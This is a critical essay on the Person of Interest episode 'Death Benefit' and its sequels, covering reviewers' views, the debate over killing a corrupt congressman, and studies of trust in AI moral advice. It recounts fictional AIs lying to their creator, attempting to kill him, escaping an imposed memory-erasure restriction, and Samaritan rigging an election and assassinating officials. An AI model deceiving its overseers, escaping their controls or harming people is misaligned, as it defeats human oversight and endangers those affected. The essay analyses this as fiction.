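Doux Reviews found the first two-thirds "extremely unremarkable", a standard case with a few minutes of shock at the end. Dyess-Nugent enjoyed the same stretch as a "fun little romp" with crisp dialogue and a rare chance for Jim Caviezel to be funny. One viewer on DVD Talk had expected a boring political episode but reconsidered once Samaritan came into it, while another said that keeping up with so many factions and machines had become work. Mark Watches later made a good case for the slow opening. Every threat to McCourt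 turns out to be harmless because he gets along with everybody, and on this reading the false alarms are early evidence that he does so by making deals with anyone who asks.

The critic at Doux Reviews also asked how Finch had missed McCourt's corruption. The trades were only two weeks old, but that is a weak excuse, because Finch had already read McCourt's wife's e-mail. If he had checked the stock portfolio on the first day, he would have learned that McCourt was no enemy of Decima, and Reese might never have kidnapped McCourt. Adams found it bewildering that Decima's men, who were there to protect McCourt, fired at Reese from a distance with McCourt close by. Adams admits that this fooled him, but it is hard to defend except as a way to fool the audience.

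One SpoilerTV commenter objected that Finch, who had built the Machine, walked away from a problem of his own making and left Reese and the wounded Shaw as "sitting ducks". TV Tropes explains that he leaves because Decima will hunt him first and his friends are safer without him. Doux Reviews had considered both guilt and caution as possible motives, and the episode leaves the question open.

The most serious doubt came from a reader of Doux Reviews who had believed that Reese went through with the killing. The reader found this easier to believe because McCourt was a "slimeball", and wondered whether the scene would have felt the same with a thoroughly decent man or an innocent child. Reese's argument should not depend on McCourt's character, because the bill threatens people and would be just as dangerous if its sponsor were an honest congressman who believed in it and had never taken a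 stock tip. Yet a commenter on SpoilerTV would probably have killed McCourt "simply because he's so unethical", and the argument on DVD Talk relied heavily on the word "corrupt". The writers gave viewers a reason to want McCourt dead by making him a crook, and that reason has nothing to do with how many lives his death might save.

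## How later episodes and later readers judged the refusal, 2014 to 2026

Samaritan comes fully online in "Deus Ex Machina", the season finale, which CBS broadcast on 13 May 2014, four weeks after "Death Benefit". During a blackout in New York, Vigilance kidnaps Finch, Control, Senator Garrison and a fourth defendant and tries them for the government's surveillance. A bomb explodes in the courthouse basement, Greer gets all of the NSA's feeds, and Samaritan begins choosing people to kill. "Any chance we had of stopping it ended when we didn't kill the congressman," Root says in dialogue quoted in the Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*. In the same dialogue, she tells Finch and Reese to abandon their library and live under new identities.

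### Root's verdict and Greer's other plan

Root says only that the team lost its chance, not that killing McCourt would have worked. The chance may have been small, but Reese's argument holds even for a small chance if enough lives were at stake, so even this cautious reading supports him. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review of the finale turns her remark into the stronger claim that the team could have avoided all of this by being willing to kill the congressman. It says dozens of innocent people died because Reese and Shaw were unwilling (Shaw had argued for the killing), then asks whether they should have committed murder and leaves the answer to the audience.

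Most of those dozens presumably died in the bombing, before Samaritan was fully running. Hersh, the government assassin who found the bomb, also found Vigilance's own technicians dead in the building, so Greer's people apparently planted it.

The finale also reveals that Greer secretly created Vigilance. In a flashback to 2010, an unknown contact recruits Peter Brandt through a computer in a storage container, renames him Peter Collier and invites him to lead the group. Two years later the same contact presses him to do more. Collier thinks the whole world is watching his trial, but the broadcast has only one viewer. The order of events makes Greer's purpose fairly clear. He built up a terrorist threat and let it do something terrible so that he would get the feeds he wanted. Doux Reviews compares this to a plot in the spy series *Alias*, in which the villains destroy cities to make money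 from rebuilding them.

This weakens Root's claim. Greer had been preparing another way to win over the government for about four years before McCourt took his stock tips. If Reese had shot McCourt, Greer would still have had Vigilance, the bomb and his contact in the Senate. He might have blamed the murder on Vigilance, though McCourt's public opposition to surveillance would have made him an odd target for the group.

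It doesn't refute her, though. Greer bribed McCourt, so he presumably thought he needed him. He may have needed the bomb to make officials want Samaritan and McCourt to get the legislation through the House. In that case, killing McCourt would at least have delayed Samaritan until Greer found another congressman. If the bombing alone was enough, killing McCourt would have achieved nothing. That seems a little more likely, because Greer gets the full feeds soon after the explosion and the wiki's account of the finale mentions no vote in Congress. McCourt's help was certainly not enough without the bombing, or Greer would not have needed it.

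Root may also be speaking only for herself. When she has a message from the Machine, she says so, as she does with the message that hope is still left in Pandora's box. She doesn't attribute the remark about McCourt to the Machine. Her estimate may have come from it, but its message to Finch contains no reproach. Viewers in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on the finale didn't discuss the remark. They were more interested in Vigilance, and one who watched in 2015 had guessed the secret because the group seemed too incompetent for what it was managing to do.

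Finch still opposes killing at this point. Doux Reviews notes that he protests when Greer is about to kill Collier, who had kidnapped Finch. He testifies that the Machine had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives before he handed it over, but that he doesn't know whether he was right to build it.

Greg Plageman expected both Finch's testimony and the quarrel over McCourt to matter in the fourth season. In *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem* (Roffman, 2014), he asked what Finch would do now that he had expressed his ambivalence on the stand and told Reese "this is where I get off", which is probably Plageman's paraphrase of "a place I can't go". He said he and Nolan were exploring how Finch would reconcile his life with two such machines in the world.

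In the same interview, Nolan said the writers had discussed whether Samaritan should come online at the end of the third season or the fourth, and had decided to "go for it". So Samaritan was going to start eventually, whatever Finch did, because the writers wanted the story it would give them. The finale shows the consequences they chose for Finch's refusal, and it is poor evidence of what would probably happen if someone spared a corrupt congressman.

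### Finch and the Machine after the refusal

Finch had better grounds than Reese and Shaw for suspecting a number that seemed to call for a murder, but he didn't explain them in the house. "Prophets", the fifth episode of the fourth season, shows in flashbacks how he destroyed one version of the Machine after another. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever*, one version lied to him and a later one tried to kill him by tampering with the building's ventilation. PopMatters counts forty-odd failures. Finch came to trust the Machine only after he forced it to erase its memories every night, and by April 2014 it had escaped that restriction.

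Root explains the Machine's safety differently, telling Finch, "The difference between Samaritan and the Machine is you." Gizmodo's reviewer takes this to mean that the Machine's relationships shape its ethics more than its programming does. If so, Finch could have defended his refusal by pointing to its consequences. A Machine that saw its closest human friend agree to murder might have learned that murder was acceptable, and it would have gone on making decisions about other people for years. But nothing in these episodes shows the Machine learning anything from McCourt's survival.

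Finch had already tried to teach it that lesson. PopMatters quotes a flashback in a later episode, "If-Then-Else", in which he ends a course of chess lessons by telling the Machine that "people are not a thing that you can sacrifice". A Machine that had absorbed this would be unlikely to ask for McCourt's death. Yet in the episode's main story, it simulates many ways of getting the team out of a gunfight and chooses one that doesn't save everybody. So it accepts some deaths, but risking allies who are already under fire is very different from having a prisoner shot.

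At the end of "Prophets", Finch walks up to a surveillance camera and tells the Machine it is time they talked. This is sensible, but he might have done it before Reese drew his gun in "Death Benefit".

Samaritan, meanwhile, is willing to kill politicians. In "Prophets" it rigs an election for governor of New York, and then one of its agents assassinates the winner so that her deputy, whom it wanted all along, can take office. Greer explains the principle to Control in "YHWH", the season finale of 5 May 2015. The Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* quotes him as saying, "Kill a few people at random, nothing changes. But kill the right people..." Reese could have said much the same about McCourt. Greer's use of the argument doesn't make it wrong, but his "right people" turn out to be the many people who threaten Samaritan's operations.

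Claire Mahoney, a young Samaritan recruit whom Finch first meets in "Nautilus", later makes a more appealing case. She tells him that Samaritan can do tremendous good by ordering human affairs, with what PopMatters calls "a bit of collateral damage". If she is even partly right, Reese's count of the lives at stake was too high, because he didn't subtract the people Samaritan would save.

"YHWH" also contains the Machine's fullest statement to Finch up to then. With Samaritan close to destroying it, the Machine apologises for failing him and says, "I didn't know how to win. I had to invent new rules." A suspicious viewer could take this as a confession about McCourt, but the Machine mentions no particular case and could be referring to many other unusual things it had done. It then says it had thought Finch would want it to stay alive, and that if he thinks it has lost its way, "maybe I should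 die". This bears on the suspicion that the Machine wanted McCourt dead to protect itself. If it would accept its own destruction on Finch's word, it probably cared less about surviving than that suspicion requires, at least by 2015.

Finch finally gives way in "The Day the World Went Away", the hundredth episode, which CBS broadcast on 31 May 2016. Samaritan's agents kill Root and Carl Elias, a mob boss who is protecting Finch. In police custody, Finch says he must either keep playing by his own rules, and let his friends die and the world suffer, or allow the Machine to do what is necessary to beat Samaritan. He chooses the second and vows to kill Samaritan.

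In the house, Reese used Carter's death to argue for killing McCourt, and Finch did not accept the argument. Two years later, the deaths of his own friends change Finch's mind. Grief doesn't make the argument any better, but Finch has also now watched Samaritan kill, whereas in 2014 he had only a forecast of what it would do.

Finch is still not agreeing to what he refused in 2014, because his target is Samaritan, an AI. He eventually destroys it with a virus that also destroys the Machine, although a new version of the Machine survives. If the Machine is alive and can suffer, as PopMatters argues, then Finch does sacrifice an innocent. Reese dies making sure that Samaritan's last backup is destroyed too, but his death doesn't break a rule against murder because he gives his own life.

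Discussing the change in TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution*, Nolan said "it's not like we're saying Finch's philosophy all these years was wrong", only that events had challenged it. But he also talked about Finch getting "off the sidelines", which makes the earlier restraint sound a bit like spectating.

In the hundredth episode, Finch's own number comes up, and the team correctly assumes that he needs protection. Reese realises only later that the Machine was also warning them about what Finch might do. Nobody supposes that the Machine wants Finch dead, which makes it easier to believe that McCourt's number was a warning too. However, Finch had rebuilt the Machine between the two episodes, and it may have worked slightly differently.

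### Later readers

Mark Oshiro's 2017 review of "Death Benefit" for Mark Watches focused more on complicity, or what people allow and profit from without doing it themselves, than on whether Reese should have fired. Oshiro saw McCourt as representing the politicians who traded away privacy, probably made money from it, and had little to fear from the result. McCourt's confidence that the public would forget struck Oshiro as the most chilling part. Oshiro had known people who were content to lose their privacy, and have others lose theirs, as long as they felt safe.

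This is a good account of McCourt, but if people share the blame for what they allow, then Finch shares some of the blame for Samaritan, since he left the house with McCourt's deal intact. Oshiro doesn't pursue this and praises Finch as "incredibly consistent". Finch could answer that allowing a harm is not as bad as committing murder, which is roughly Foot's view, but he would still have to admit that allowing it is bad.

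Most other later writing is about the series as a whole and doesn't discuss this episode. One example is Rhee (2018), *드라마 &lt;퍼슨 오브 인터레스트&gt; 속 인공지능의 의미 연구*, a Korean study that compares the series' AIs with Asimov's laws of robotics. Rhee finds three messages in the series, about people's control of their own data, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and blind faith in technology. The last could apply to Shaw, though her faith in the Machine wasn't entirely blind, since it rested on the Machine's record.

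Grondin and Hogue, in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, likewise treat the whole series as a cautionary tale, in their case about the national security state. Abigail Nussbaum's complaint in PopMatters bears more directly on the argument in the house. She objects that the series never questions the Machine's original purpose and takes constant terrorism for granted. Reese's reminder about the relevant numbers rests on the same assumption, which Finch doesn't challenge.

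Sheriff (2021), writing in the student magazine *I, Science*, discusses the series through the trolley problem. She thinks its choices are harder than the original because Finch taught the Machine to treat every life as sacred, and she asks whether an AI should at some point defer to a person. "Death Benefit" complicates that question because the Machine left the decision to three people, who couldn't agree.

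The retrospectives were written after the series had ended. Semafor wrote in May 2025 that the Machine begins as sinister and becomes sympathetic and even heroic. Someone who watches "Death Benefit" knowing this will probably trust the Machine more than viewers could in April 2014, and may judge Finch more harshly for not trusting it. SlashFilm's anniversary article, *15 Years Ago Today* (Motamayor, 2026), praises the series for its "prescient thoughts on AI".

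The Spanish blog Microsiervos comes closest to Finch's problem without naming the episode. In *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, Wicho (2026), who had just watched all five seasons on Netflix, lists among the show's themes whether the end justifies the means, which decisions people can delegate to an AI whose alignment they doubt, and how rigidly someone can hold to their values when everything suggests they are making a mistake. Everything did suggest that to Finch by 2016, but in the house in 2014 the suggestion came mainly from Reese and Shaw.

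### Experiments on AI advice to sacrifice someone

Psychologists have studied how people react when an AI recommends killing one person to save others. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. Utilitarianism is the view that acts should be judged by the total welfare they produce.

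In the first study, 1,008 participants each read two dilemmas, with an adviser's recommendation on each. Some participants saw only AI advisers and the rest saw only human ones. In one dilemma, a death was the means of saving others, such as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, such as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. One adviser recommended the sacrifice, and the other rejected it, saying that killing is just wrong.

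Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, even when the advice was the same, and blamed people more for following the AI. They also had less trust in advisers who recommended someone's death as the means of saving others. This was partly because many participants disagreed with the advice, but a smaller effect remained after Myers and Everett allowed for that disagreement.

The case of the baby in the cellar is more like McCourt's than it looks, because the others there would be just as safe if the baby vanished. Participants were nearly split, averaging 0.21 points against smothering the baby on a scale from −3 to +3. They might have been more willing to sacrifice McCourt, who was a crook and knew what he was doing.

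A second study, with 1,030 participants, again found that people trusted AI advisers and utilitarian advisers less. But when Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending a killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones. They suggest that an AI might usefully raise options that people would be reluctant to raise themselves. Reese may have had this advantage in the house, where he presented the murder as the Machine's idea rather than his own.

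The last two studies had 189 and 377 participants and compared advisers across several versions of one dilemma. In the final study, an armed man has planted explosives in an office and will call off the explosion if an employee kills a random colleague. The killing would save five people in the first version and about a thousand in a later one. Participants most trusted the adviser who always said no, and had less trust in one who switched to yes at a thousand. When they had to pick the adviser most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent chose the one who always said yes. Judging by these results, people would tend to trust Finch more than Reese, and would not be surprised to hear that the Machine wanted McCourt dead.

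They would not necessarily be right. Myers and Everett point out that an adviser can give good advice and lose trust for it. Their participants also rated strangers, whereas Finch's team had relied on the Machine for years. The participants read short written cases in which the outcomes were certain and the victims usually innocent, and they never had to act on the advice. Even the AI advisers in the experiments tended to score above the midpoint for trust.

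Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found less trust in AI advisers than in human ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Participants still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules.

Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that an AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and that bad reasons could make it less persuasive. This makes it less strange that Reese and Shaw were ready to act on a nine-digit number without an explanation, although the study's participants were considering everyday dilemmas, not whether to kill a congressman.
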